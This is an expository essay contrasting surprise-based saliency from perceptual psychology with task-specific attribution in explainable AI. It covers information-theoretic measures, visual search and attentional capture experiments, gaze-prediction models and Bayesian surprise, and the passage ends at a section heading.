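# Surprise-based saliency and task-specific attribution: two accounts of what a model finds informative

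## Two meanings of saliency, and the terms needed to compare them

Saliency is the degree to which one part of an input, such as a pixel in a picture or a moment in a recording, stands out or matters. The word has two meanings in work on neural networks, which a white image with a single black pixel can illustrate. A person who looks at the image notices the pixel at once. But the pixel may not affect the answer of an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. In that case, changing the pixel to white leaves the classifier's answer and confidence the same.

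In the older sense, from perceptual psychology, an observation is salient when it is unexpected, whatever the observer is trying to do. In the sense common in explainable AI, the field that tries to account for the outputs of machine-learning models, part of an input is salient when it affects a model's output or error on a particular task. The black pixel is highly salient in the first sense and not at all salient in the second. Here, "surprise-based saliency" refers to the psychological sense and "task-specific attribution" to the one from explainable AI.

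Vision researchers use surprise-based saliency to model attention, for instance to predict where people will look first. Engineers use such predictions to decide which regions of a picture to keep sharp when compressing it. Task-specific attribution is used to check models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, it helps with triage, debugging and initial auditing, but is insufficient on its own to explain a model's internal computation.

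The black pixel comes from a 2023 conference paper on forecasting models, *Why Did This Model Forecast This Future?* by Raman, Nonnemaker and colleagues. Their version has no classifier. They use the pixel to illustrate "bottom-up" saliency, and add an example that unfolds over time, in which a viewer is watching a static landscape when a bird suddenly flies in. Psychologists call attention bottom-up when the stimulus itself draws it, and top-down when the observer's goals direct it. Raman and colleagues prefer a bottom-up definition for explaining forecasts because it does not depend on an error metric chosen for one task. However, a measure that ignores the task will not help a doctor find out which part of a scan changed a diagnosis.

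### Models, predictions and saliency maps

A trained model is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called parameters. Training runs the function on many examples and changes the parameters a little at a time so that the outputs fit the examples better. After training, the parameters usually stay fixed. An image classifier, for example, takes a list of pixel values as input and outputs a score for each category.

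A standard last step turns those scores into probabilities that sum to one, for example 90% dog and 10% cat. The result is a predicted distribution, which gives a probability for every possible answer. Forecasting models can also produce distributions. A model of pedestrians might output a distribution over the places where a person could be in three seconds, whereas a point forecast would give only one place.

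A loss measures how wrong a prediction is, given the correct answer. For a forecast of a quantity, a common choice is the squared difference, so a forecast of 20 degrees on a day that reaches 23 has a loss of 9. For a classifier, the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct category. Training lowers the average loss over the training examples. Whatever the formula, computing a loss requires the correct answer.

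A saliency map scores every part of an input, such as each pixel, word or moment in time. For an image, it usually appears as a heatmap. Both kinds of saliency produce such maps, so they are easy to confuse. For the white image, a surprise-based map has one bright point on a dark background, but a map of the classifier's sensitivity has nothing at that point.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a model whose score for a category is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. If pixel 7 has weight 3, raising its value by one unit raises the score by 3, so the size of the weight measures the pixel's importance. Near any particular image, a weighted sum approximates a deep network's score, and its weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to each pixel. The paper's saliency map consists of the absolute values of these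 derivatives. A pixel that doesn't affect the score has a derivative of zero, and so a saliency of zero, however odd it looks to a person.

### Shannon surprise, entropy and KL divergence

Measuring how unexpected something is requires a few quantities from information theory. They all use logarithms, and when the base is 2, their unit is the bit.

**Shannon surprise**, also called surprisal or self-information, is the negative logarithm of an observation's probability, −log₂ p(x). Suppose the white image has 100 × 100 pixels and we take each colour's probability from its frequency in the image. Black then has probability 1/10,000, so the black pixel has a surprise of −log₂(1/10,000) ≈ 13.3 bits. Each white pixel has a surprise of about 0.00014 bits.

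Those figures depend on where the probabilities come from, so surprise is always relative to something, even when no task is involved. *The Effect of Distortions on the Prediction of Visual Attention* (2016) describes two models of visual attention that use different references. AIM, by Bruce and colleagues, measures the surprise of a patch relative to its surroundings, while SUN, by Zhang and colleagues, measures it relative to the statistics of natural images. Dark pixels are common in photographs, so the colour black would lose most of its 13.3 bits if the probabilities came from a photograph collection, though an isolated dot on a blank ground might still be rare as a pattern. In the preprint that preceded the conference paper, Raman, Hung and Loog (2022) use an earlier definition of Loog's, which compares each location with the other locations in the same image.

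**Entropy** measures the uncertainty of a distribution as its average Shannon surprise, H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). An even split between dog and cat has an entropy of 1 bit. A prediction of 90% dog and 10% cat has 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 0.47 bits. The colours in the white image have an entropy of only about 0.0015 bits, because a pixel picked at random is almost certainly white. So a distribution can have very low entropy even when one of its possible outcomes is very surprising.

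For continuous quantities such as position or temperature, an integral replaces the sum, and the result is called differential entropy. It can be negative, and a single value means little without its unit of measurement. For example, a quantity spread evenly over an interval half a unit long has a differential entropy of −1 bit. Differences between two values are safer to interpret, because doubling the interval's length raises the entropy by one bit whatever the unit.

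**KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence** measures how far one distribution P is from another, Q: D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂[p(x)/q(x)]. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. If a prediction moves from an even split (Q) to 90/10 (P), the divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.74 bits, so the order matters. Bayesian surprise is the KL divergence between an observer's beliefs before and after an observation.

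A prediction's entropy can stay the same even when the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is large. If a prediction flips from 90% dog to 90% cat, the entropy is 0.47 bits both before and after, but the divergence between the two predictions is about 2.5 bits. A score must therefore measure change in the prediction itself, not only in its certainty, to detect the flip. Researchers on visual attention have used both quantities. *Fast non parametric entropy estimation for spatial-temporal saliency method* (2013) proposes measuring saliency by either the KL divergence or the uncertainty that remains about a patch once its surroundings are known. On the entropy version, a patch that its surroundings predict well gets a low score.

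### Three questions behind the word "informative"

People often explain saliency as informativeness, but that term is ambiguous too. An observation can be informative about the world in general, about a chosen target, or about the error relative to a known answer. A small invented example shows how these differ.

A weather model gives a 50% chance of rain tomorrow. The station then records a meteor, which has probability 1/1024 on any given evening and leaves the forecast unchanged. It also records a fall in air pressure, which happens on one evening in four and raises the chance of rain to 90%. The model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome.

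| Observation | Shannon surprise | KL divergence between new and old forecast | Change in loss if it rains | Change in loss if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meteor | 10 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Fall in pressure | 2 bits | 0.53 bits | −0.85 bits | +2.32 bits |

As news about the world in general, the meteor wins easily. This is the ranking of surprise-based saliency, which needs no target at all.

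The meteor gives no information about tomorrow's rain, and the fall in pressure gives half a bit. Forecast-based saliency scores observations in this way, by how much each one changes the distribution that a model predicts for a chosen target. The method of Raman and colleagues is forecast-based because it scores moments by the change in the model's uncertainty about a future window that a person has picked. They describe the result as task-agnostic. It doesn't depend on an error metric, but someone still has to choose the window, so it deserves its own place between the two older notions. The underlying idea also appears outside work on saliency. *Predictability, complexity and learning* defines the information that the past provides about the future as the average reduction in the future's entropy once the past is known.

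The last two columns show the loss-based form of task-specific attribution, which requires knowing the outcome. The pressure reading improves the forecast if it rains and makes it a good deal worse if it stays dry, although the reading and the model are the same in both cases. Weighting the two changes in loss by the model's new probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, gives an average fall of 0.53 bits, which is exactly the KL divergence in the middle of the table. The divergence is therefore the expected improvement if the new probabilities are correct, and only outcomes can show whether they are.

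Pan, Hu and Chen (2021) measured saliency in forecasting by the error between a model's point forecast and the true future. Raman and colleagues object that the choice of error is arbitrary and that the true future is unavailable when the model is in use. The second objection is hard to dispute, since someone who asks today why a model expects rain tomorrow can't yet check the forecast against the outcome.

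This does not count against task-specific attribution in general, because many of its methods don't use a loss. Simonyan and colleagues differentiate the score of a category, and they draw their maps for whichever category the network scores highest. Training the network required labels, but producing a map for a new image does not. Among later methods, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) distinguishes gradient methods, which differentiate the output with respect to the input pixels, from propagation methods, which redistribute the output score backwards through the layers until every input has a share. Neither kind needs a loss. In the weather case, an output-based method could show that the pressure reading raised the probability of rain by 40 percentage points, without any record of whether it rained.

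Output-based attribution and forecast-based saliency are similar in that both work without the true answer. But output-based attribution usually tracks one number, such as the score for "dog", while forecast-based saliency tracks the whole predicted distribution. The difference is slight when there are only two possible answers, because one probability determines the other. When there are many, an observation can leave the probability of "dog" unchanged while moving most of the remaining probability from "cat" to "fox", a shift that only a measure over the whole distribution would detect.

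### An unsettled vocabulary

Writers in explainable AI do not keep to these distinctions. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2019) complained in their survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, that "there is absolutely no consistency behind what is known as saliency maps", heatmaps, attribution and similar approaches. They also found "feature importance" and "feature relevance" used for the same concept, and blamed the inconsistency on the field's youth. Raman and colleagues quote the complaint as part of their case for a definition from outside explainable AI.

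In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) still find no consensus on what the maps are for, though the field is no longer so young. Their examples all concern task-specific attribution, but even there the question can vary. "Why husky?" and "why husky and not shih-tzu?" require different maps of the same photograph, and fur texture that separates the two breeds may be irrelevant to "why dog and not cat?".

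The older meaning has returned to explainable AI as a suspected problem. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) use "salience" for conspicuous image structure, such as sharp edges. They distinguish it from task-informativeness, which is a feature's statistical association with the target.

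## Saliency in perceptual psychology, and whether it is independent of the task

Much of what psychologists know about conspicuous items comes from visual search experiments, in which a person looks for a target among other items on a screen and presses a key when they find it. The experimenter varies the number of items, called the set size. If each extra item adds to the reaction time, the person is probably checking items one by one or in small groups. If extra items add almost nothing, the target must stand out from the whole display at once.

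### From pop-out to a computed map

People find a red bar among green bars about as quickly when there are thirty bars as when there are five. Psychologists call this effect pop-out, and call an item with a unique colour, shape or orientation a singleton. A red vertical bar among red horizontal and green vertical bars does not pop out, because no single feature sets it apart, and search time grows with each added bar. To explain the difference, Treisman and Gelade (1980) proposed in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* that the visual system registers simple features such as colour and orientation across the whole field in parallel, but that people must attend to a location to combine the features there into an object.

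Koch and Ullman (1985) proposed a mechanism for choosing where attention goes. Separate maps for colour, orientation and other features feed into one saliency map, which gives each location a score. Attention moves to the location with the highest score, and inhibition then lowers that score so that attention can move to the next highest. The saliency map doesn't record which feature made a location stand out, so an odd colour and an odd orientation compete on one scale.

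Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998) turned this proposal into a program that takes a colour image and returns a saliency map. It works in four steps:

1. **Feature channels.** The program makes a series of progressively smaller and blurrier copies of the image. From them it computes intensity, two colour contrasts (red against green, blue against yellow) and the strength of edges at four orientations.
2. **Centre-surround differences.** At each location, the program subtracts a blurry copy of a channel from a sharper one. The sharper copy gives the value at a small centre and the blurry one gives the average of the neighbourhood. The difference is near zero on a plain wall and large at a lamp on that wall. Using several pairs of scales gives 42 maps in all.
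3. **Normalisation.** The program rescales every map to the same maximum, M, and computes the average of the other local peaks, m. It then multiplies the map by (M − m)², which favours maps with one outstanding peak.
4. **Sum.** The program adds up the maps for intensity, for colour and for orientation, normalises the three results, and averages them.

Normalisation produces the pop-out. For example, a display might contain one red vertical bar among green vertical bars, with M set to 10. The red bar is the only strong peak in the red–green map, so if the other peaks average 1, the multiplier is 81. Every bar produces a similar peak in the map for vertical edges, so if the other peaks average 9, the multiplier is 1. The colour map therefore dominates the sum, and the red bar gets the highest saliency. The calculation uses no task or memory, so a given picture always gets the same map.

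Li Zhaoping proposed in the late 1990s that the brain computes such a map in the primary visual cortex (V1), where visual signals first enter the cortex. Neurons in V1 respond to small patches of the visual field, and many prefer a particular orientation or colour. Neighbouring neurons with similar preferences suppress one another. If a single left-tilted bar appears among right-tilted ones, the neurons responding to the right-tilted bars suppress each other, while those responding to the left-tilted bar escape this suppression and fire more strongly. On this hypothesis, the saliency of a location is the response of its most active neuron, whereas Itti and colleagues average over features.

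The hypothesis predicts that an item shown to a different eye from all the others should attract attention even if it looks the same, because V1 is the only visual area of the cortex whose neurons distinguish which eye a signal came from. Experiments confirmed this. People searching for a visibly unique letter often looked first at an ordinary letter shown to a different eye from the rest, even though they could not tell it apart from its neighbours. That result is hard to explain if the saliency map arises only in higher brain areas. It also means that an item can be salient without looking unusual to the observer. Recordings from monkeys support the hypothesis too, though some data conflict with it.

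### Local contrast and violated expectation

Both accounts so far define saliency by local contrast, the difference between an item and its neighbours. But an item can also stand out because it differs from what the observer expected from earlier displays. The first red letter among green ones stands out in both ways. By the hundredth such trial, the contrast is the same, but the observer has come to expect the red letter.

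Experimenters can separate the effect of saliency from that of the task by showing a singleton once, without warning, after many displays that contained none. Gibson and Jiang (1998) tried this with eight briefly presented letters in *Surprise! An Unexpected Color Singleton Does Not Capture Attention in Visual Search*. When the target first appeared in a new colour, people identified it no better than before, and improved only once they had learned that the colour was useful.

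Horstmann (2002), in *Evidence for attentional capture by a surprising color singleton in visual search*, reached the opposite conclusion by changing the timing. In his first experiment, coloured markers showed the positions of 12 letters 500 milliseconds before the letters appeared. The markers all had the same colour until one unannounced trial, when the marker at the target's position had a new colour. Accuracy on that trial was higher than before, and matched accuracy in later trials where the odd colour always marked the target. In a second experiment the new colour appeared at the same moment as the letters, as in Gibson and Jiang's design, and the benefit disappeared. In a third, the letters stayed on the screen and Horstmann measured reaction time, which depended on set size in the ordinary trials but not in the surprise trial.

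Surprise therefore seems to direct attention, but slowly. Later experiments by Horstmann found no benefit when the new colour appeared 200 milliseconds before the letters, but a clear benefit when it appeared 400 milliseconds before. Attention to an expected singleton is about 300 milliseconds faster than attention to a surprising one.

These results leave open whether the observers responded to the broken expectation or to a strong contrast they had no reason to ignore. Horstmann's *Attentional Capture by an Unannounced Color Singleton Depends on Expectation Discrepancy* (2005) addresses this by keeping the surprise trial almost the same and changing what came before it. Each person saw 48 ordinary trials, then one in which the target was a colour singleton, then more singleton trials. The table shows how much search time each extra letter added.

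| What people saw in the first 48 trials | Ordinary trials | Surprise trial | Later trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| All letters green; target then turns white | 71 ms | 11 ms | 9 ms |
| One random letter white; target then turns red | 91 ms | 86 ms | 10 ms |
| Displays all in one colour, then all in another; target then has the earlier colour | 74 ms | 62 ms | 6 ms |

The singleton drew attention to the target at once in the first row but not in the second, even though a red letter among green ones is also a strong contrast. The second group had learned to ignore odd colours, which could explain their result. That learning can't explain the same result in the third group, who had seen both colours but never a singleton before the surprise trial. A model that computes contrast from the current image would assign the singleton a high value in every row, so it can't explain why only the first group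 was drawn to it.

The third group showed that surprise also interrupts people, even when it doesn't guide their eyes. When the whole display changed colour at trial 25, the mean reaction time rose from 944 to 1,282 milliseconds, but the time added by each extra letter did not change significantly.

Horstmann distinguishes events that violate an expectation from events that are merely improbable. A traffic light may have only a 10% chance of turning red as a driver approaches, but the driver knows that it can and is not surprised when it does. The event still carries 3.3 bits by the formula in the previous section, so Shannon surprise alone doesn't capture the psychological concept. Itti and Baldi's measure is based on change in belief instead. The next section describes the measure and their test of it on human gaze.

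People can miss even a clear violation of their expectations. In surprise experiments, about 20% of participants miss the change. Simons and Chabris (1999) found that many people counting basketball passes failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. Horstmann points out that the gorilla's colour and walking movement fitted the scene, and that only its identity was unexpected. He argues that people can detect a discrepancy in a simple feature before attending to it, but usually have to attend to an object to notice that it doesn't belong.

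Surprise can also recur when a change is repeated. Fuchs-Leitner, Horstmann and Ansorge (2026), in *Wouldn't It Be Nice to Not Fall for It Twice?*, showed people one target letter and one distractor in fixed colours, then swapped the colours without warning after 50 or 75 trials, and later swapped them back. In the group that went through three swaps, reaction times averaged 646 milliseconds before a swap, 950 just after it and 723 a few trials later. The slowdown did not differ reliably between the first swap and the later ones, but the analysis included only 16 people from this group, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Some of the delay may also come from a habit of looking for the old target colour, which would slow people down even without surprise.

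### The dispute over attentional capture

The evidence so far suggests that saliency depends on the observer's past as well as on the image. Researchers have disagreed since the early 1990s about whether it also depends on the observer's current goal.

Jan Theeuwes argues that the most salient item in a display captures attention whatever the observer wants. His main evidence comes from the additional singleton task, whose history he reviews in *35+ years of the additional singleton task* (Theeuwes, 2026). People look for a green diamond among green circles and report the direction of a line inside it. On some trials one of the circles is red. People know the red circle is never the target, but it slows them by about 20 to 30 milliseconds, even after 2,000 trials. A distractor that is less salient than the diamond has no such effect. Theeuwes argues that the delay occurs because people attend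 to the distractor, rather than because they take longer to choose between two unusual items. He cites experiments with a letter inside the distractor. Responses were slower when that letter conflicted with the one in the target, so people must have processed it.

Folk, Remington and Johnston (1992) argued that attentional capture depends on what the observer is looking for. In their experiments, a cue flashed just before the search display, at a location that did not predict where the target would be. A colour cue drew attention when people were looking for a coloured target, and a suddenly appearing cue drew attention when they were looking for a suddenly appearing target. Cues that did not match what people were looking for had little or no effect. On this view, a person sets up a kind of filter in advance, and whatever passes through it captures attention automatically.

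Each side can explain the other's results. Bacon and Egeth (1994) suggested that people in Theeuwes's task look for anything unique, since that is enough to find a lone diamond, so the red circle would also match their goal. When Bacon and Egeth changed the displays so that this strategy no longer worked, the interference disappeared. Theeuwes replies to Folk and colleagues that the non-matching cues did capture attention, but that people shifted their attention away before the search display appeared. This is hard to refute with reaction times alone, because very brief capture barely affects them.

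Neural recordings partly resolve this problem. Theeuwes describes an experiment by Klink and colleagues in which macaques did an eye-movement version of the task. The monkeys looked straight at the target and seemed to ignore the distractor. But neurons in V4, a visual area beyond V1, first responded more strongly at the distractor's location, and responded less strongly there only about 150 milliseconds later.

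That sequence resembles a compromise proposed in *Progress Toward Resolving the Attentional Capture Debate* (Luck, Gaspelin and colleagues, 2020), written by researchers from several sides of the dispute, including Folk and Theeuwes. In this account, a salient item automatically produces a signal that pulls attention towards it, but the observer can suppress the signal and so prevent capture. In supporting experiments, Gaspelin and colleagues briefly showed letters inside the search items. People looking for a specific shape reported fewer letters from the salient distractor than from ordinary items, as if they had inhibited its location.

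The compromise did not end the dispute. Eimer (2021) replied with *Why signal suppression cannot resolve the attentional capture debate*, and Lamy (2021), in *The attentional capture debate*, objected that the compromise glosses over important differences between the accounts. Theeuwes himself has since turned against it. In *The Attentional Capture Debate* (2023), he argues that the experiments that found suppression used small or varied displays in which the target was hard to find, so people searched a few items at a time and a distractor outside this narrow "attentional window" could not capture their attention. He and Wang found suppression with four items on the screen, but with ten items people reported more letters from the distractor than from other items.

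There are good reasons to doubt that the attentional window explains everything. In *A Critique of the Attentional Window Account of Capture Failures*, Gaspelin, Egeth and Luck (2023) point out that in many experiments without capture, people took in enough information from across the display to guide attention to the target's shape. In *Shattering the Attentional Window*, Lien and Ruthruff (2023) cite easy searches in which colour singletons did not capture attention and difficult ones in which suddenly appearing items did. They think the deciding factor is whether people are searching for any singleton or for something specific. Theeuwes acknowledges two recent studies that varied the size of the window and found no effect on capture.

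Most researchers in this debate accept that a salient item can produce a signal independently of the observer's goals, but they disagree about whether those goals can suppress the signal before attention moves. It is therefore easier to defend the claim that the saliency map is independent of the task than the claim that where people attend is.

### Past selection and reward

In 2012 Awh, Belopolsky and Theeuwes argued that the division into bottom-up and top-down attention was flawed because some influences fit neither category. They called one of these influences selection history. If someone has just selected red targets many times, red items keep attracting their attention for a while, even when they are looking for something else.

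In Theeuwes's 1991 version of his task, the colours and shapes of the target and distractor changed at random between trials. The distractor slowed responses by about 130 milliseconds, compared with 20 to 30 milliseconds in the fixed version. Later studies attributed most of the extra delay to carry-over from the previous trial. For example, a red distractor is much harder to ignore if the last target was red.

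Experience can also reduce a distractor's effect. According to *Within-trial and across-trial distractor rejection mechanisms*, an irrelevant colour singleton interferes less when such singletons are common, when its colour is frequent, and when it appears where distractors usually do. When Adam and colleagues showed people just one distractor in a whole experiment, it caused delays of roughly 370 to 580 milliseconds, 9 to 15 times the usual size. Theeuwes suggests that the singleton captures attention in all these cases, and that practice mainly helps people shift their attention away from it sooner.

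A measure based on expectation would predict these effects, since a rare distractor is more surprising than a common one. But the evidence is mixed. Folk and Remington found that uninformative cues captured attention only when they were unlikely, while a 2018 paper reports the opposite in its title, *Cue predictability does not modulate bottom-up attentional capture*.

The effect of reward on attention is harder to explain by surprise. Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011) paid people for finding targets of certain colours, then gave them a new search in which colour earned them nothing. Items in a colour that had earned high rewards still slowed them down. The colour was by then familiar and irrelevant to the task, so neither surprise nor the current goal explains why it attracted attention.

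### Task and meaning in eye movements

The influence of the task is easier to see in pictures of real scenes than in search displays, which are simple by design. The classic demonstration is in Alfred Yarbus's *Eye Movements and Vision*, published in English in 1967. Yarbus recorded one person's gaze on Ilya Repin's painting of a man returning unexpectedly to his family, and repeated the recording with different instructions. The viewer looked mostly at faces when asked for the people's ages, and more at the furniture and clothes when asked about the family's wealth. Because the picture stayed the same, a map computed from it alone could not have predicted the change.

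One viewer and one painting are weak evidence for a general law. Greene, Liu and Wolfe (2012), in *Reconsidering Yarbus*, recorded the eye movements of more people looking at many photographs, and trained classifiers to infer the task from summaries of those movements. The classifiers could identify the picture and the viewer, but could not identify the task better than chance. Borji and Itti (2014), in *Defending Yarbus*, reanalysed the same data with other methods and identified the task correctly in about a third of cases, compared with a quarter expected by chance. The effect of the task is therefore real but can be small, at least for similar instructions and ordinary photographs.

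Meaning may guide gaze even without a specific task. Henderson and Hayes (2017) cut photographs of scenes into small overlapping patches and asked people to rate how informative or recognisable each patch was. They averaged the ratings into a "meaning map" of each scene and compared it with a saliency map computed from contrast. Both maps predicted where other people looked, but the maps overlap because objects tend to have edges and contrasting colours. When Henderson and Hayes controlled for this overlap, only the meaning map still predicted gaze.

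Pedziwiatr and colleagues (2021) disputed this interpretation. They found that a neural network trained to predict gaze did so better than meaning maps. They also tested pairs of scenes in which an object either belonged or did not. People looked more at the object when it did not belong, but neither the meaning maps nor the network predicted this difference. They concluded that meaning maps measure complex visual features that usually occur alongside meaning. Henderson and colleagues answered that the raters had seen each patch in isolation, so the maps were intended to measure only local meaning and could not show whether an object belonged in its scene.

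The misplaced object is also an example of surprise, because it attracts gaze by violating an expectation about the whole scene. Local contrast cannot measure that violation. A later section describes attempts to use neural networks to predict fixations from violated expectations.

### How much of human gaze the models explain

Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2014), in *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?*, use information theory to put claims about what guides gaze on a common scale. They treat each saliency map as a probability distribution over where a person might look next. A good model gives high probability to the spots where people fixate, meaning where their eyes rest.

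People tend to look at the centre of a screen whatever is on it, so a model shouldn't get credit for predicting that. Kümmerer and colleagues therefore compare each model with a baseline built from fixations on other images. The information gain is the average, over all fixations, of

log₂ [ p(location | image) / p(location) ],

where the upper probability comes from the model and the lower one from the baseline. If the baseline gives a fixated spot a probability of 1/1,000 and the model gives it 1/250, the gain for that fixation is 2 bits.

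They define image-based saliency as the same ratio, computed with the true distributions of fixations. This differs from the surprise of an image patch. Even an ordinary face can have high saliency under this definition, because people reliably look at faces.

To estimate an upper limit, the researchers predicted each person's fixations from those of everyone else who had viewed the same image. This "gold standard" gained 2.1 bits per fixation over the assumption that people look everywhere equally. A baseline that used only people's tendency to look at the middle gained 0.89 bits, leaving about 1.2 bits to be explained by the content of the image. The best model of the time, an ensemble of neural networks, reached 1.29 bits, or 34% of the possible gain over the baseline. Before the researchers added a correction for the centre, many of the models did worse than the baseline, so knowing that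 people look at the middle was more useful than those models' analysis of the image.

Features learned for object recognition closed most of the gap. DeepGaze II (2016), also by Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge, takes features from a network trained to name objects and trains only a small additional network on human fixations. It explained about 87% of the possible gain. Low-level features are still useful. *Understanding Low- and High-Level Contributions to Fixation Prediction* (2017) compares DeepGaze II with a model that has the same kind of additional network but receives only simple contrast features. The contrast model outperformed every earlier model without features from object recognition, and it predicted a substantial share of individual fixations better than DeepGaze II.

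More recent models come close to the gold standard on the usual benchmarks, but their performance depends on how the gaze data were collected. In *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (2025), Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge report that performance falls by around 40% when a model trained on one eye-movement dataset is tested on another. Training on more varied datasets did not remove the gap. Much of it came from differences such as how strongly people favoured the centre of the image and how widely their fixations spread, and adjusting fewer than 20 parameters for each dataset closed more than three quarters of the gap.

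## Surprise as a quantity: rarity, belief change and Loog's closed form

An observation can surprise someone because it is improbable, or because it changes what they believe. The two often coincide, but Horstmann's example of a driver who expects some traffic lights to turn red shows that one can occur without the other. Researchers have turned each idea into a formula and tested it on human gaze. Marco Loog later derived another formula for rarity that uses only a location's immediate neighbourhood.

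### Rarity within an image and rarity in the world

In *Saliency Based on Information Maximization* (2005), Bruce and Tsotsos proposed that people look where an image carries the most information. Their model scores each location by the Shannon surprise of the small patch around it, −log p(patch). The hard part is estimating this probability, because a 7×7-pixel colour patch consists of 147 numbers and one image contains far too few patches to show how often each combination occurs.

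Bruce and Tsotsos get around this with independent component analysis, a method that finds a set of basic patterns whose strengths vary as independently of one another as possible. They applied it to 360,000 patches from 3,600 natural images. Many of the resulting patterns resemble the edges and bars to which neurons in the primary visual cortex respond. For a new image, the model then works as follows:

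1. It describes every patch by the strength of each pattern in it.
2. For each pattern separately, it estimates how common every strength is across the whole image.
3. It multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of the patch, and takes minus the logarithm.

Multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding surprises. If one pattern's strength occurs in 1 of 8 patches (3 bits) and another's occurs in 1 of 32 (5 bits), the two together contribute 8 bits. This is exact only if the strengths are independent, which is approximately true at best.

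Earlier models measured a patch's saliency by the entropy of the values inside it, that is, by how varied they are. To show how entropy differs from Shannon surprise, Bruce and Tsotsos use a photograph of candles in many colours and orientations, with an empty area on the left. People look at the empty area, although its entropy is the lowest in the picture. Its Shannon surprise is high because surprise measures how much a patch differs from the rest of the picture, and almost everything else is cluttered.

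To test their rarity-based model, Bruce and Tsotsos recorded the eye movements of 20 people who looked at 120 colour photographs for four seconds each, with no instruction except to observe them. The model separated the places where people looked from other places about as well as Itti and Koch's model, which uses local contrast, even though Bruce and Tsotsos had not tuned any parameters to the gaze data.

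*SUN* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2008) also scores features by their Shannon surprise, but takes the probabilities from a collection of natural images instead of the picture itself. This choice can matter a lot. Suppose that striped patches fill 90% of a close-up of a zebra and plain grey patches fill the rest, while in a large collection of photographs 1% of patches have such stripes and 60% are plain.

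| Source of the probabilities | Surprise of a striped patch | Surprise of a plain patch |
|---|---|---|
| The same image | 0.15 bits | 3.32 bits |
| A collection of natural images | 6.64 bits | 0.74 bits |

The ranking reverses, although the picture and the formula are the same. Neither answer is wrong, because the first measures what stands out from the rest of the picture and the second measures what would stand out to someone who has seen many other pictures.

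Pop-out is easier to explain with probabilities estimated from the image itself. Vertical and horizontal edges are both common in the world, so with probabilities estimated from a collection of photographs, a lone vertical bar is about as surprising as the horizontal bars around it, unless the features also describe the bar's surroundings. But a measure based on one image can't account for what the observer has seen before.

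Zhang and colleagues derive their measure from the problem of finding a target, so it has a second term when the observer is looking for something. The total is then the pointwise mutual information between the features and the target, log[p(features | target)/p(features)]. If half of all post boxes in a town are red but only one object in 50 is, red scores log₂(0.5/0.02) ≈ 4.6 bits for someone looking for a post box. Without a target, only the bottom-up saliency term remains, so the framework gives both a task-free and a task-specific score.

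Whether a saliency score uses a logarithm matters much less than which probabilities it uses. *The Effect of Distortions on the Prediction of Visual Attention* describes a model by Torralba in which bottom-up saliency is inversely proportional to the probability of the features. The score 1/p ranks locations in the same order as −log p, so the two maps differ only in how strongly they emphasise the peaks.

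### Surprise as a change in belief

Under all these measures, a rare event counts as surprising even if the observer learns nothing from it. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, measure what the observer learns. They describe an observer by a set of hypotheses, or models, about the world and a probability for each. When an observation D arrives, Bayes' theorem turns the prior probability P(M) of each model M into a posterior probability:

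P(M | D) = P(D | M) P(M) / P(D).

Bayesian surprise is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, with the posterior first:

S(D) = D(posterior ‖ prior) = Σ P(M | D) log [P(M | D) / P(M)].

An integral replaces the sum if the models form a continuous range. An observation that leaves every probability unchanged has a surprise of zero, however rare it is. Itti and Baldi call a doubling of a single model's probability one "wow".

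A coin shows how this differs from Shannon surprise. The hypotheses are the possible values of θ, the coin's long-run share of heads. The beta distribution, Beta(a, b), is a common way to represent beliefs about such a share, and its mean is a/(a + b). Beta(1, 1) gives all values of θ equal weight. Each head adds 1 to a and each tail adds 1 to b, so an observer who starts with Beta(1, 1) and sees 99 heads and 99 tails ends with Beta(100, 100), which is concentrated near one half.

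Both observers give the next toss a 50% chance of heads, so heads has 1 bit of Shannon surprise for each. But the first observer's belief moves from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(2, 1), and the second's only from Beta(100, 100) to Beta(101, 100). For the first observer, the posterior density is 2θ times the prior density, so the divergence is the average of ln(2θ) under the posterior, which is ln 2 − 1/2 ≈ 0.19 nats. The same calculation for the second observer gives about 0.0025 nats. Nats are the unit for natural logarithms, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.

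| Earlier tosses | Prior belief | New toss | Shannon surprise | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1, 1) | Heads | 0.69 nats | 0.19 nats |
| 99 heads, 99 tails | Beta(100, 100) | Heads | 0.69 nats | 0.0025 nats |
| 9 heads | Beta(10, 1) | Heads | 0.10 nats | 0.0044 nats |
| 9 heads | Beta(10, 1) | Tails | 2.40 nats | 0.38 nats |

The two measures rank the second and third rows in opposite orders. A head from a coin with a long, even record is much less predictable than a tenth head in a row, but it changes the observer's beliefs less.

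Bayes' theorem implies that Bayesian surprise equals Shannon surprise minus the average of −log P(D | M) under the posterior. This average is the surprise that remains after the observer has learned from the observation. For the first toss it is 0.5 nats, so the Bayesian surprise is 0.69 − 0.5 = 0.19 nats. For the coin with the long record, nearly all of the 0.69 nats remain, because the observer already knew that the coin was unpredictable.

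Similarly, if the driver's belief about the traffic light is Beta(10, 90), a red light produces 3.3 bits (2.3 nats) of Shannon surprise but only 0.04 nats of Bayesian surprise.

Some researchers put the prior first in the KL divergence, rather than the posterior. This order would raise the score for the first toss from 0.19 to 0.31 nats, but the score for the coin with the long record would still round to 0.0025. Values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same order.

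### Television snow and the limits of outlier detection

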